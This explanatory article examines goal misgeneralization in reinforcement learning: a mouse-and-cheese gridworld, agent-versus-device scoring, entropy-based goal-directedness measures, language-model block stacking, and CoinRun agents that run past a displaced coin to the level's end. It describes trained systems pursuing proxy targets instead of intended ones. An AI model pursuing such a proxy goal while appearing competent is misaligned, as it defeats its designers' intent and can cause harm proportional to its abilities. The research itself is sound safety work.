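# Goal or skill: what trained networks do when the target is moved

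## Two readings of a trained network that training cannot separate

Goal misgeneralization is a failure in which a trained machine-learning system keeps its abilities in a new situation but uses them to pursue something other than what its designers rewarded. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) gave the first experimental demonstrations in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, using neural networks that play simple video games. They distinguished it from the more familiar failure in which a system does nothing useful in a new situation. The distinction matters for safety because a competent system with the wrong target can do as much damage as its abilities allow, whereas an incompetent one causes accidents.

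The name implies that the network pursues the wrong goal, though, which assumes that it pursues a goal at all. Good results in training do not establish that. On what can be called the skill reading, the network has learned responses that worked in training and does not steer towards any outcome. On the goal reading, it steers towards some outcome and changes its route when the situation changes.

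### Policies, rewards and levels

Both readings concern a policy: the rule, here a neural network, that turns what an agent observes into its next action. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, describes the loop in which a policy operates. The agent acts, its environment sends back a new observation, and the policy picks the next action. A reward function attaches a number to each step, such as 1 for reaching a piece of cheese and 0 for everything else. Reinforcement learning is the family of methods that search for a policy with a high total reward. Usually later rewards count for a little less, so that the quantity to maximise, the return, is

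V = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …],

where r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, γ is a number just below 1, and E is the average over whatever is random. The network starts with random weights and plays many episodes, and after each batch the training algorithm adjusts the weights so that actions followed by higher returns become more likely. The reward scores what the agent does. It does not score how the network arrives at it.

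An agent that trains on one fixed game can do well by memorizing it, so researchers turned to procedural generation, in which a program creates each level from a random seed. A level is one instance of the game, with its own layout and object positions. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) introduced sixteen such games, known as Procgen. When the researchers trained agents on levels in a fixed order, the agents became competent at the first several levels in most of the games. Shuffling the order revealed that the agents had learned almost nothing about the game in general. Even with varied training sets, agents sometimes needed as many as 10,000 levels before they did as well on new levels as on the ones they had trained on.

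*A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes between testing an agent on new levels from the same generator and testing it on levels from a different distribution. The second case is a distribution shift, which is a difference between the situations a network was trained on and those it now encounters. If the generator always put the cheese in one corner during training and now puts it anywhere, that is a distribution shift, however many mazes the agent has seen.

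### One maze, four policies

Take a mouse in the maze below. Dots are open squares, # marks a wall, S is the start and C the cheese.

```
     A  B  C  D  E
5    #  #  .  .  C
4    #  #  .  #  .
3    .  .  .  #  .
2    .  #  .  #  .
1    S  #  .  .  .
```

The mouse moves one square up, down, left or right, and a move into a wall or off the board leaves it where it is. Reaching the cheese gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. In training, the cheese is always on E5, the top-right corner, and the mouse always starts on A1. The shortest route takes eight moves, through A2, A3, B3, C3, C4, C5 and D5 to E5. A longer route, of twelve moves, leaves the first at C3 and goes down to C1, along the bottom to E1 and up the right-hand side to E5.

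Four policies take the eight-move route:

- The cheese-walker finds the cheese and takes the shortest open path to it.
- The corner-walker takes the shortest open path to the top-right corner, whatever lies there.
- The replay makes the moves up, up, right, right, up, up, right, right, in that order, and then stops.
- The reflex goes up if the square above is free, and otherwise right.

The cheese-walker and the corner-walker fit the goal reading, and the replay and the reflex fit the skill reading. All four policies reach the cheese on the eighth move, so with γ = 0.99 each earns a discounted reward of 0.99⁷, or about 0.93. No policy can earn more, because no route is shorter. More training on this maze would not separate them, since they all make the same moves.

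Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, prove a general version of this for pairs of goals. They call a training environment ambiguous between two goals if both goals make exactly the same policies optimal in every situation available for training. If the goals differ greatly in some other situation, and the training method may return any policy that is optimal in training, then it may return one that pursues the wrong goal outside training. This result depends heavily on the assumption that any optimal policy may be returned, whereas real training methods favour some equally good policies over others. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, attribute this preference to the network's inductive biases, which are its built-in leanings towards some solutions, and to chance effects such as its random initial weights, neither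 of which has much to do with what the designers intended.

Would more varied training settle the matter? Partly. If a generator draws new walls for every level, the replay fails almost at once, and the reflex fails wherever going up leads into a dead end. Langosco and colleagues accordingly list varied training among the preconditions of goal misgeneralization, since without it agents tend to memorise action sequences. But new walls do nothing to separate the cheese from the corner as long as the cheese stays in the corner. For that the training set needs levels of another kind, which Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, define with this same example of a mouse, a cheese and a corner. The corner is here a proxy, something that went along with the intended target in training and can come apart from it later. A level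 is non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the intended target:

argmax V(proxy) ⊆ argmax V(intended).

A level in which both targets call for the same behaviour never gives a training signal against pursuing the proxy. A few distinguishing levels, in which the targets call for different behaviour, may not be enough to train the proxy out. If returns run from 0 to 1 and one training level in a hundred is distinguishing, a network that always walks to the corner loses at most 0.01 on average by failing all of those levels, provided it does as well as possible on the rest. Training that stops within 0.01 of the best possible score can therefore produce such a network.

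### Moving the cheese, moving the start, blocking the route

Three tests each change one thing, with no further training. In the first, the cheese moves to E1, the bottom-right corner. In the second, the cheese is back on E5 and the mouse starts on D1. In the third, the mouse and the cheese start where they did in training, but a new wall fills D5, which turns C4 and C5 into a dead end on the usual route.

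| Policy | Cheese moved to E1 | Start moved to D1 | Wall added on D5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese-walker | Reaches the cheese in 8 moves | Reaches the cheese in 5 moves | Turns down at C3, reaches the cheese in 12 moves |
| Corner-walker | Goes to E5, no cheese | Reaches the cheese in 5 moves | Turns down at C3, reaches the cheese in 12 moves |
| Replay | Goes to E5, no cheese | Stops on E3, no cheese | Stops on C5, no cheese |
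| Reflex | Goes to E5, no cheese | Reaches the cheese in 5 moves | Stuck on C5, no cheese |

Moving the cheese distinguishes the cheese-walker from the other three policies, which all still walk to the empty corner by the usual route. It does not distinguish the policy that steers for the corner from the two that steer for no target. Adding the wall shows which policies find another way to E5, but it cannot separate the cheese-walker from the corner-seeking policy, because the cheese and the corner are both still at E5. Moving the cheese therefore shows which target a policy follows, if it follows one, but an experiment must also block the route or move the start to show whether the policy follows a target at all.

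This fits the definition proposed in *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022), that agents are, roughly, systems that would adapt their policy if their actions influenced the world differently. The wall on D5 makes such a change, because a step to the right from C5 used to lead towards the cheese and now leads nowhere.

Moving the start is the weaker test in this maze. The replay fails from D1 because the wall above blocks its first two moves, but the reflex gets home from every open square. Even the replay would get home from C1 or E1, where the walls block only moves it doesn't need. Seeing the mouse get home from one new start is therefore not enough to conclude that it has a goal.

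Reaching the cheese after the other changes doesn't quite prove that a mouse was aiming for it either. Suppose a mouse always keeps its left side to a wall. Starting from A1, facing up, it takes the same eight-move route as the rest. It then passes all three tests without having a target, because following the walls eventually brings it past the cheese. The difference shows in the length of its trips. It takes 12 moves instead of 8 when the cheese moves, 15 instead of 5 from D1 (again facing up), and 16 instead of 12 with the wall on D5, because it walks into the pocket and out again. Psychologists who study how infants understand action use the same clue. *AGENT* (2021), a set of test videos for AI models that draws on the infant studies, treats an agent as pursuing a goal when it takes an efficient path given the obstacles, and therefore a different path when the obstacles change.

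### The same test on rats

Experimental psychologists had a similar argument about rats in the 1940s and 1950s. Goodman (2021), in *Place vs. Response Learning*, recounts the dispute between Edward Tolman, who held that rats learn where the food is, and Clark Hull, who held that they learn which way to turn. In one standard experiment, a rat always enters a plus-shaped maze from the north arm and finds food in the west arm. "Go to that place" and "turn right" then produce the same behaviour, and the experimenter separates them by starting the rat from the south. Neither theory explained all the results. After a little training most rats went to the place, but after a lot of training most made the old turn. The maze, stress and the number of visible landmarks also affected the result. There is likewise no reason to assume that a network must permanently be one or the other.

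Blocking the route has worked less well as a test. Tolman's group trained rats on a roundabout path to food, then blocked the path and offered a fan of new ones, and 19 of 53 rats chose the one that led towards the food's old location. The result became a textbook demonstration that rats carry a map in their heads. Duvelle and Grieves (2026), in *Tolman's Sunburst Maze 80 Years on*, reviewed 47 experiments of this design, including the original, and found shortcut-taking above chance in only 17% of them. More often the animals chose paths next to the old one or showed no preference. They may still have been after the food but not known the layout well enough to find another way to it. Similarly, if a network takes an efficient detour when its route is blocked, that is good evidence that it has a target, but if it fails, it may have no target or may only be unable to plan the detour.

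### Three outcomes of a shift

After a distribution shift, one of three things can happen. The policy may reach the intended target, as the cheese-walker does throughout. It may stay competent but head for something else, as the corner-walker does when the cheese moves, which is called goal misgeneralization. Or it may get stuck, die or wander without doing anything effective, which is a capability failure like that of the reflex on C5. In a talk on their paper, Langosco and colleagues produced a capability failure in a video game just by changing the contrast of the picture the agent sees.

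Trained networks do behave in these ways. Langosco and colleagues' agents ran past a coin to the end of a platform level and walked to the empty corner of a maze. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) found that maze agents choose quite consistently between pairs of objects, even though training never required them to choose.

The replay and the reflex make the classification awkward. When only the cheese moves, both walk to an empty corner, and an observer would record goal misgeneralization, although neither has a goal to misgeneralize. Shah and colleagues accept something like this. By their definition, a policy's behaviour is consistent with a goal if one can view it as performing that task well in the setting at hand, and the network need not represent the goal. Moving the cheese therefore reveals an apparent target, the outcome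 that best describes where the policy goes under the new conditions. The wall on D5 is needed to show that this description soon fails for two of the four policies. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) goes further and denies that anyone can measure goal-directedness objectively, arguing that a verdict is only a statement of how well some formal model fits the system. That does not seem reason enough to stop asking whether a policy has a goal, since some models fit much better than others, and in a small enough gridworld one can compute the difference.

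## Scoring the two readings in a small gridworld

One can compare the two readings by turning each into a forecast of the policy's moves and checking which forecast fits better. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) builds such a test on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that we may credit a thing with goals when doing so helps to predict it. Crediting a falling stone with a wish to reach the ground doesn't help, because the wish would not explain why the stone follows a parabola. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "start heating when it is too cold" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple descriptions. The network that proposes moves in the Go program AlphaGo only reacts to the current board, but "it wants to win" is a far shorter description than a list of its weights.

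### Agents and devices

In this test a device is a rule that maps what the system observes to an action, and an agent is a system described by the reward it pursues. These are formal versions of the skill reading and the goal reading. The evidence is a trajectory τ, the sequence of positions and moves that an observer records. Langosco and colleagues write the two forecasts as

p_agt(τ) = Σ_R p_agt(τ | R) η_agt(R)

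p_dev(τ) = Σ_d p_dev(τ | d) η_dev(d).

Here η is a prior, the weight that each reward R or device d gets before anyone looks at the trajectory. Each sum is called a mixture. The agent mixture is the probability of seeing τ if one first draws a reward at random and then lets an agent pursue it, and the device mixture is the same thing for a randomly drawn device. If agents and devices start out equally likely, Bayes' rule gives

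p(agent | τ) = p_agt(τ) / (p_agt(τ) + p_dev(τ)).

An agent takes a best move for its reward with probability 1 − ε and otherwise makes a mistake, taking some other move. The calculation averages over every ε from 0 to 1. The only inputs to each device are its last move and the kind of square that lies ahead in that direction.

The maze from the previous section has only 16 open squares, so we can do this by hand. Each open square gets a weight of 1/16 as a possible target. If the target is E5, each of the eight moves on the training route is the only best move, so the whole route has probability (1 − ε)⁸, which averages to 1/9 over ε. E5 alone therefore contributes 1/16 × 1/9 = 1/144 to p_agt, and the other squares can only add to that.

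The device calculation assumes that the mouse starts facing up. The first time it meets a given situation, each of the four moves has probability 1/4. If it keeps making the same move in that situation, the probability of that move rises to 2/5 the second time and 3/6 the third. On the training route, the mouse meets an open square while heading up three times and a wall while heading up twice, and it responds the same way each time. It meets three other situations once each. The device mixture is therefore 1/20 × 1/10 × (1/4)³ = 1/12,800. The agent mixture is at least 89 times larger, so the probability of an agent is about 0.99.

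Probabilities like these soon become tiny, so both papers report −log p, using natural logarithms. A lower number means a better forecast, and a difference of 1 means the probabilities differ by a factor of about 2.7. Orseau and colleagues steered a marker around a gridworld by hand, with four coloured balloons as the only possible targets. When the marker ran in circles, the device description scored 18.0 and the agent description 37.5. When it turned at each wall, much like the wall-following mouse, the scores were 20.1 and 45.6. When it went straight to a balloon, the device description scored 18.2 and the agent description 11.3. The agent description still scored better when the marker took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away, because the balloon was hard to reach by accident. Neither description did well on 100 random moves, though the device description scored slightly better.

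### Four trajectories and their scores

Langosco and colleagues used the test to define goal misgeneralization. A policy misgeneralizes if its reward in the new environment is low and, on average over the trajectories it produces there, p_agt(τ) > p_dev(τ). If the device mixture is the larger one, the failure is one of capability. The same calculation also yields an apparent target, since the rewards that best predict the trajectory end up with the most weight:

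η_agt(R | τ) ∝ p_agt(τ | R) η_agt(R).

To check the definition, Laurent Orseau ran the test for them in a grid of 20 by 20 squares. The four balloons gave way to a much larger family of rewards, one for each accessible square s:

R_s(s′) = 1 if s′ = s, and 0 otherwise.

These rewards and one for the goal's current position all had equal weight. The researchers scripted four types of trajectory to imitate policies they wanted to tell apart, and did not train a network for this experiment.

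| Trajectory | How the researchers produced it | −log p_agt | −log p_dev | p(agent \| τ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In training | Shortest path to the goal in its fixed place | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goal misgeneralization | Goal moved, shortest path to its old place | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Capability failure | Up to 50 random moves, joining the old route to the goal if it happens to cross it | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
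| Robust | Goal moved, shortest path to its new place | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

Only comparisons within a row matter, because longer trajectories are less probable under any description. For the training trajectory, the gap is 20.8 − 5.7 = 15.1, so the agent mixture is e^15.1, or about 3.6 million, times larger. For the capability failure, the device mixture is larger, with a gap of 72 − 69 = 3, so the probability of an agent is 1/(1 + e³) = 0.047. The published figure is 0.0674. Rounding can explain the difference, because 72 and 69 are rounded to whole numbers. The true gap could be anywhere between 2 and 4, and a gap of 2.63 gives 0.0674.

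The definition classifies the scripted cases correctly. Walking to the goal's old location earns no reward but looks like agent behavior, so it counts as goal misgeneralization, while random wandering does not.

Langosco and colleagues present the other three rows as three ways the same trained policy might turn out. One is a policy that has memorised the route from start to goal and cannot find the goal from anywhere else. In training, that policy walks the shortest path to the goal, which scores 0.9999 for an agent (top row). Once the start moves, the same policy scores 0.0674. The score depends only on the trajectory, so in the small maze, too, the replay and the reflex get the same 0.99 as the cheese-walker. Even a very high score in training is therefore no evidence against the skill reading, so the definition refers only to trajectories from the new environment.

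One detail of the set-up makes this a little less clear. In the main text, the start and goal are both fixed during training, but according to the appendix, every training trajectory began on a random square. No single memorised route could produce all of these trajectories, although any one of them could still be a memorised route.

### What the score depends on

Even in a new environment, the result depends on which rewards and devices the observer put on the list. Suppose a mouse walks the full width of an empty 20 by 20 grid, 19 moves to the right. The device mixture gives this walk a probability of 1/1,540. If all 400 squares are possible targets, the agent mixture gives it about 1/8,000, which favors the device by five to one. If only four squares are possible targets, including the one where the walk ends, the agent mixture gives the same walk about 1/80, which favors the agent by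 nineteen to one. Orseau and colleagues accept this dependence and call the result a subjective probability, which includes the observer's biases and background knowledge.

"Keep moving right" is one of the simplest devices, but it is not a reward in the family R_s, because every reward in that family specifies a place rather than a direction. Langosco and colleagues ascribe this objective to their agent in the platform game CoinRun. The version of the test that they validated would therefore tend to classify this behaviour as a device, although their paper treats it as the pursuit of a goal.

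The family can also make a stuck mouse look like an agent. With the wall on D5, the replay spends its last two moves bumping against that wall from C5. If the reward for being on a square continues for as long as the mouse stays there, as the formula for R_s allows, these eight moves are perfect behaviour for a mouse whose target is C5. The agent mixture is then at least 1/1,215 and the device mixture 1/16,000, which favours an agent whose target is the square where the mouse got stuck by at least thirteen to one. The capability failure in the table scored as a device because it wandered, so a policy that freezes might score as an agent instead.

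The devices do not cover the whole skill reading either. A device's only inputs are its last move and the square ahead, so it cannot count its steps and generally cannot express a memorised route, especially one that turns in open space. So when p_agt exceeds p_dev, aiming for a square has outscored only a set of reflexes with very limited inputs, and a richer set of skills might have done better.

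To avoid these problems, one might put every possible device on the list, and Orseau and colleagues considered doing this with all computable devices, weighted by program length. But one of those programs is a planner that takes a goal as input, so every agent is also a device, with a fixed penalty for the extra length. Even a long trajectory can never favour agents by more than that penalty. Penalising slow programs solves this, but planning is slow and the scheme doesn't penalise agents for it, so nearly everything may then look like an agent. To correct for this, they add a penalty on complicated goals, which seems rather arbitrary.

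The agent mixture needs the best moves for every reward on the list, which are easy to compute for 400 squares but infeasible to compute for everything a network might pursue in a video game. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge this limit and did not run the test on their own trained networks. In *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, Xu and Rivera (2024) point out that Orseau and colleagues had tried it only in small gridworlds. Xu and Rivera instead train a classifier to distinguish policies that are nearly optimal for some random reward from policies drawn at random. In their toy environments of ten states, the best clue was whether the policy ever stayed in the same state, which the randomly drawn policies did more often.

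Abdel Sadek and colleagues don't use the mixtures. They specify the proxy in advance and run the trained policy on distinguishing levels. If the policy did well on ordinary levels and gets a high proxy return on these, they diagnose goal misgeneralization. This test takes little compute and works for large networks but, like moving the cheese, it cannot distinguish the corner-walker from the replay.

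### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

A later measure drops the devices and gives a graded score. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, start from a utility function U, which can be any way of assigning value to outcomes, and ask how well the assumption that a policy pursues U predicts its actions, compared with guessing at random. Pursuing U can mean pursuing it well or badly. For each level of expected utility that is attainable, they therefore take the most random policy that attains it, so as to assume nothing else about the agent. The maximum entropy goal-directedness of a policy π is the score of the best predictor among these:

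MEG_U(π) = max_q E_π[ Σ_t ( log q(a_t | s_t) − log(1/|A|) ) ],

where q ranges over the maximally random policies, a_t is the action in situation s_t, and |A| is the number of available actions. In a gridworld q has a single dial, β. At β = 0 it chooses at random, and as β grows it concentrates on the best moves.

In their example, a mouse has cheese either to its left or its right and goes towards it 80% of the time. The best predictor also assigns 80% to the cheese side, so its average log score is 0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2 = −0.50. A coin-flip prediction scores log ½ = −0.69. The difference, 0.19, is the mouse's goal-directedness towards cheese. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options. A mouse that always avoids the cheese also scores 0.69, because the measure depends on how unlikely the result is to be an accident, not on its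 direction.

This repairs two of the defects above. The utility can now reward every step to the right as well as reaching a particular square. And when nobody knows what goal the policy might have, a neural network can stand in for U and be trained to find the utility that best predicts the policy, although it may miss the best one. MacDermott and colleagues tried both versions in CliffWorld, a grid of 4 by 10 squares with a cliff along one edge and a wind that sometimes blows the agent towards it. The best policy for a single goal square scored 37.8 with respect to its actual reward. With goal regions of two, three and four squares, the scores were only 21.4, 16.8 and 18.9, because a larger goal is easier to reach without trying. With a learned utility the score stayed between 32 and 36. The policy always went to the nearest goal squares, so a narrower goal than the one it was optimal for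 predicted it better. The apparent target therefore differed from the intended one even though the conditions had not changed.

The new measure is worse at distinguishing a goal from a skill, though, because it compares the goal hypothesis only with random choice. Each move on the eight-move route is the only best one out of four, so all four policies in the maze, including the reflex, get the maximum score with respect to the cheese, 8 log 4 or about 11.1. MacDermott and colleagues state that the score holds only for the conditions under which it is measured, and that a proxy can predict just as well there as the true goal. They suggest recomputing it after interventions on the environment, such as blocking a route, but leave this to future work.

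The score also depends on which outcomes U may refer to. If those include its own actions, any policy that never acts at random is maximally goal-directed towards them. Measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it writes would therefore be pointless.

### Separating ability from effort

All these measures give a low score to a policy that has a target but lacks the skill to reach it, a possibility that Tolman's rats already raised. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, correct for this by measuring ability separately. They define goal-directedness as

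GD(π, c, R) = (E[R_π] − E[R_π₀]) / (max_{π′ ∈ Π_c} E[R_π′] − E[R_π₀]),

where R_π is the return that the policy actually gets, π₀ acts at random, and Π_c is the set of policies with the same relevant capabilities c. A score of 1 means that the agent did as well as its abilities allow, which may still be badly, and 0 means that it did no better than chance.

They applied this to language models that stacked virtual blocks by writing commands. In one task, the model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It could measure any block any number of times, but each reading was off by about 10% of the block's height. To find c, the researchers gave the model a separate task of only estimating one block's height, and recorded its errors. They then simulated a builder that made errors of that size and picked the two blocks it estimated to be tallest. Suppose random pairs give 15 cm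 on average, the simulated builder gets 18 cm and the model gets 17 cm. The model's goal-directedness is then (17 − 15)/(18 − 15), or about 0.67.

The researchers queried the eight models in March and April 2025, and the models are now several generations old. Most scored below 1 on at least some tasks, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to 1. The usual reason was careless measurement. Every model took fewer readings per block when estimating heights was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably measure again, and then built a poor pair of towers anyway. Urging Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" helped only somewhat. Gemini models generally did better when the researchers led them through the same steps one at a time in a single long conversation, so the length of the conversation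 does not explain the low scores either.

The correction depends on an accurate estimate of ability. If a model also uses less than its full ability on the small task, the estimate of its ability will be too low and its goal-directedness score too high. Everitt and colleagues assume that small tasks need less motivation, and the drop in the number of measurements supports this assumption.

The score also measures only pursuit of the goal in the prompt, so a model pursuing some other goal, such as keeping its answers short, would get a low score. One could put the return of a suspected proxy into the formula instead, but someone would have to suspect that proxy first, and a memorised solution would still score 1 wherever it works. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) combines behavioural scores with probes of the network's internal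 representations, on the grounds that behaviour alone cannot separate a missing goal from a missing ability.

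## CoinRun: the agent that runs past the coin

Since the agent mixture is infeasible to compute for a video game, the evidence comes from changing the game and watching what the network does. The best-known case is CoinRun, one of the Procgen games. The agent starts at the left end of a level and has to reach a coin at the right end, next to a wall. On the way it must jump over lava and buzzsaws and dodge moving enemies. The coin is worth 10 points, and nothing else earns points. The level ends when the agent takes the coin, hits something deadly, or reaches 1,000 steps.

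Langosco and colleagues trained their networks on 100,000 such levels for 200 million steps, with the coin always at the right-hand end. Each network receives only the current picture and has no memory of earlier ones. The picture shows only the part of the level around the agent, so the coin and the end wall are out of view for most of the way.

Networks trained on this many levels become good at the game in general. In *Understanding RL Vision*, Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) trained networks on an earlier version of CoinRun and tested them on new levels. Networks trained on 100 levels completed about 63% of the new ones, compared with 74% for those trained on 1,000 levels, 97.5% for 10,000 and 99.3% for 100,000. A network trained on 100 levels seemed to have memorised how many steps remained until the end of each.

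### Moving the coin

For the test, Langosco and colleagues put the coin at a random reachable spot. Their agents jumped and dodged as competently as before but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) trained an agent in the same way, and their paper *CoinRun* shows it jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind it.

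Other networks do the same. In *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures*, a forum post about the same project, jbkjr and Langosco (2021) tested the published network of Hilton and colleagues on levels with a moved coin. That network had trained for about 2 billion steps, ten times as many as their own network, and it also ran to the end unless it happened to hit the coin. Shah and colleagues got the same result with a different training algorithm, a network with memory, and ten random seeds.

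Langosco and colleagues tested how easily training could prevent this by training a series of agents with randomly placed coins in a varying share of the levels. A share of just 2% greatly reduced the number of runs in which the agent missed the coin and went to the end, and larger shares reduced it further. Adam Shimi, commenting on the forum post, said the 2% share reduced these runs by a factor of three. Shimi also noticed that more agents died or got stuck as the share rose, and guessed that these agents had begun to learn something harder than going right but were not yet good at it.

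Placing the coin randomly in 2% of levels has a large effect, considering how little an agent loses by ignoring the coin. The agent that Armstrong and colleagues trained still hit 59% of randomly placed coins. If 2% of levels have such coins and an agent misses 41% of them, it loses about 0.8% of the reward (0.02 × 0.41). Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that training that stops slightly short of the best score can leave a policy that ignores the coin in place, but here it mostly did not. This may be because an agent that misses the coin stays at the wall until the 1,000 steps run out, which takes up a lot of training time. If an ordinary level takes 100 steps, levels with missed coins would account for 0.8% of the levels played but nearly 8% of the steps.

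Shah and colleagues also removed the failure by varying the coin's position slightly in every level instead of widely in a few. They drew the position from three options: 80%, 90% or 100% of the level's length. Agents trained on these levels did well wherever the coin was.

That doesn't prove that the retrained agents steer for the coin. The agent starts every level at the far left, so the coin is always ahead of it. An agent that had learned only to move right by default and to touch any coin that came into view would also pass this test. It would be more informative to test whether the agent collects a coin it has already passed, because it would have to turn round to do so.

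### How many coins come by accident

An agent that runs to the right will hit many coins without aiming for them. Langosco and colleagues therefore calculated a baseline, the rate at which an agent would hit a coin that it could not see. Even the agents that had never trained with a moved coin hit it more often than this baseline. If seeing the coin made no difference, the two rates should be equal apart from chance, so these agents did not simply ignore the coin.

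This doesn't show that the coin attracted the agent. Langosco and colleagues count a run as goal misgeneralization only if the agent misses the coin and reaches the end, so the count also falls if a coin in an unfamiliar place makes the agent freeze or run into an enemy. They describe the baseline only briefly and don't make clear whether it also excludes levels in which the agent dies. If it counts every invisible coin the agent misses, part of the gap comes from the different counting rules.

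Shah and colleagues ran a cleaner comparison by testing their original agents, trained with the coin at the end of the level, with both visible and invisible coins. The agents earned nearly identical rewards in the two versions. Because the same agents played both, a difference in survival ability between agents cannot have hidden an effect of the coin. But with 1,000 episodes for each of ten seeds, the test could miss an effect of about one percentage point.

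Armstrong and colleagues used a much cruder baseline, a policy that chooses at random between moving right, jumping right and moving down and right. On random-coin levels it got the coin 55.50% of the time, and the trained agent got it 59.13% of the time. They tested the trained agent on 50,000 levels, so the sampling error on its score is only about 0.2 points, and luck is unlikely to explain the gap of 3.63 points. Better survival is a likelier explanation, because the trained agent avoids monsters and lava and so gets far enough to run into more coins. If both policies hit the same fraction of the coins they pass, the trained agent would need to get as far as the coin only 1.065 times as often as the random one (59.13/55.50) to produce the gap.

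A researcher on the original experiment confirmed to Armstrong and colleagues that the two teams had used different baselines, so the scores aren't directly comparable. The three comparisons leave open that the coin has a small influence on some agents, but none shows that any agent trained only with the coin at the end of the level goes out of its way to get it.

Armstrong and colleagues also produced an agent that goes for the coin. Their proprietary method, ACE, used unrewarded pictures from 50 new levels to construct two guesses about what the training reward had been for: reaching the right-hand end or getting the coin. A person can choose between them by looking at one typical picture for each. After more training on the coin guess, the agent got the coin in 71.70% of levels, and it went back for the coin where the standard agent kept jumping at the wall. Some of the increase may come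 from practice on the new levels, but such practice is unlikely to explain why the agent turned back.

### The actor and the critic

The network's structure makes it harder to say what the agent appears to be targeting, if not the coin. Langosco and colleagues trained the agent with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an actor-critic method. Its network has a shared body, which processes the picture, and two outputs, the actor and the critic. The actor gives each action a probability, and the agent's next move is sampled from these probabilities. The critic estimates the discounted reward still to come. Since the coin is the only reward, Hilton and colleagues interpret this estimate as the probability that the agent will complete the level, reduced according to how long that will take.

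During training the critic serves as a standard of comparison for the actor. In the simplest version, the advantage of an action is

A = r + γV(next picture) − V(current picture),

where r is the reward for that step, V is the critic's estimate and γ is 0.999 here. Suppose we scale the coin's value to 1, and a jump over a buzzsaw raises the critic's estimate from 0.80 to 0.90. The advantage is then 0.999 × 0.90 − 0.80, or about 0.10, and training makes that jump more likely in similar situations. A move that lowers the estimate becomes less likely. PPO also restrains each update. Once the probability of a good action has risen to 1.2 times its old value, the method gives no further credit for raising it in that round.

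As jbkjr and Langosco point out, the trained agent does not use the critic's value estimate to choose its actions, so the actor can take actions to which the critic assigns a low value. This disagreement rarely shows up during training, because the critic's estimates helped train the actor on the same levels, but it can show up when a level is changed.

Langosco and colleagues first examined the critic by comparing its value estimates for 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, with and without a visible coin. The estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no significant difference at any stage. They then calculated how much the estimate would change if each pixel changed slightly, and found it at least as sensitive to the end wall as to the coin. They caution that the coin may still matter somewhat. An earlier trace of one episode in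 the forum post was also consistent with a weak reaction to the coin, though the reaction to the approaching wall was far stronger.

### Through the end wall

The critic's estimates suggest that the agent's target is the wall, or the place next to it. Langosco and colleagues tested this by making the end wall permeable. An agent aiming for the wall should stop there, or come back after passing through. Instead, the agent kept moving right and went through the wall all 114 times it reached it. In the typical episode they show, the critic's estimate peaks at about step 35, when the agent is just to the left of the wall, but the actor keeps moving right.

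*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* concludes that the actor and the critic learned different proxies for reaching the coin: "move right" for the actor and "move to the wall" for the critic. One trained system therefore has two apparent targets, depending on which output is examined. Even if a critic learns to value the right thing, the actor may not pursue it.

However, calling the wall a target of the critic stretches the word, because a critic makes forecasts. In every training level, the coin was a step or two from the end wall, so a high estimate there was correct. In the changed levels, the same estimate is wrong. It would amount to a goal only if something used it to choose actions, such as a planner that searched for moves with a high estimated value. Such a planner would presumably stop at the wall. No one has identified one in the trained agent, so its behaviour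 has to be explained by the actor.

Later work gives a reason why the actor and critic might diverge. Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025), in *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, compared networks in which the actor and critic share a body with networks in which each has its own. They trained the networks on Procgen games, among others, and measured what information each body retained. Compared with a shared body, the critic's own body had 324% more information about which situations follow each other, and the actor's had 96% less. The actor's body had 23% more information about which action the agent had just taken, and the critic's had 48% less.

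Their theoretical example is an inspector on an assembly line, who only needs to tell parts to accept from parts to reject to act well, but also needs to know what is still to come to predict the total reward. The same reasoning fits CoinRun. A critic needs signs that the coin is near, such as the end wall, which is large and reliable, while an actor that has to go right anyway doesn't need them. Langosco and colleagues' actor and critic share most of their network, so findings about actors and critics with separate network bodies are at most suggestive here.

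### A direction or a destination

Descriptions of this agent vary more than they should. jbkjr and Langosco wrote of an objective like "get to the end of the level", and Jacob Hilton, commenting on their post, agreed that this was the best description. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) likewise gives the learned goal as "go to the end of the level". *Institutional AI* (2026) instead refers to "directional preferences", though it then describes the agents as heading for the end. The two descriptions imply the same behaviour on every ordinary level, but only "get to the end of the level" names an outcome the agent could steer towards.

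The permeable wall is evidence that the agent is not aiming for the wall at the end of the level. At least two possibilities remain. The agent might have the goal of reaching the point furthest to the right, wherever that is. Or it might respond to nearly every picture by moving right, adjusting for whatever obstacle is in view, which would not require a goal. The two possibilities predict different behavior in a level where the only way forward begins with a stretch to the left.

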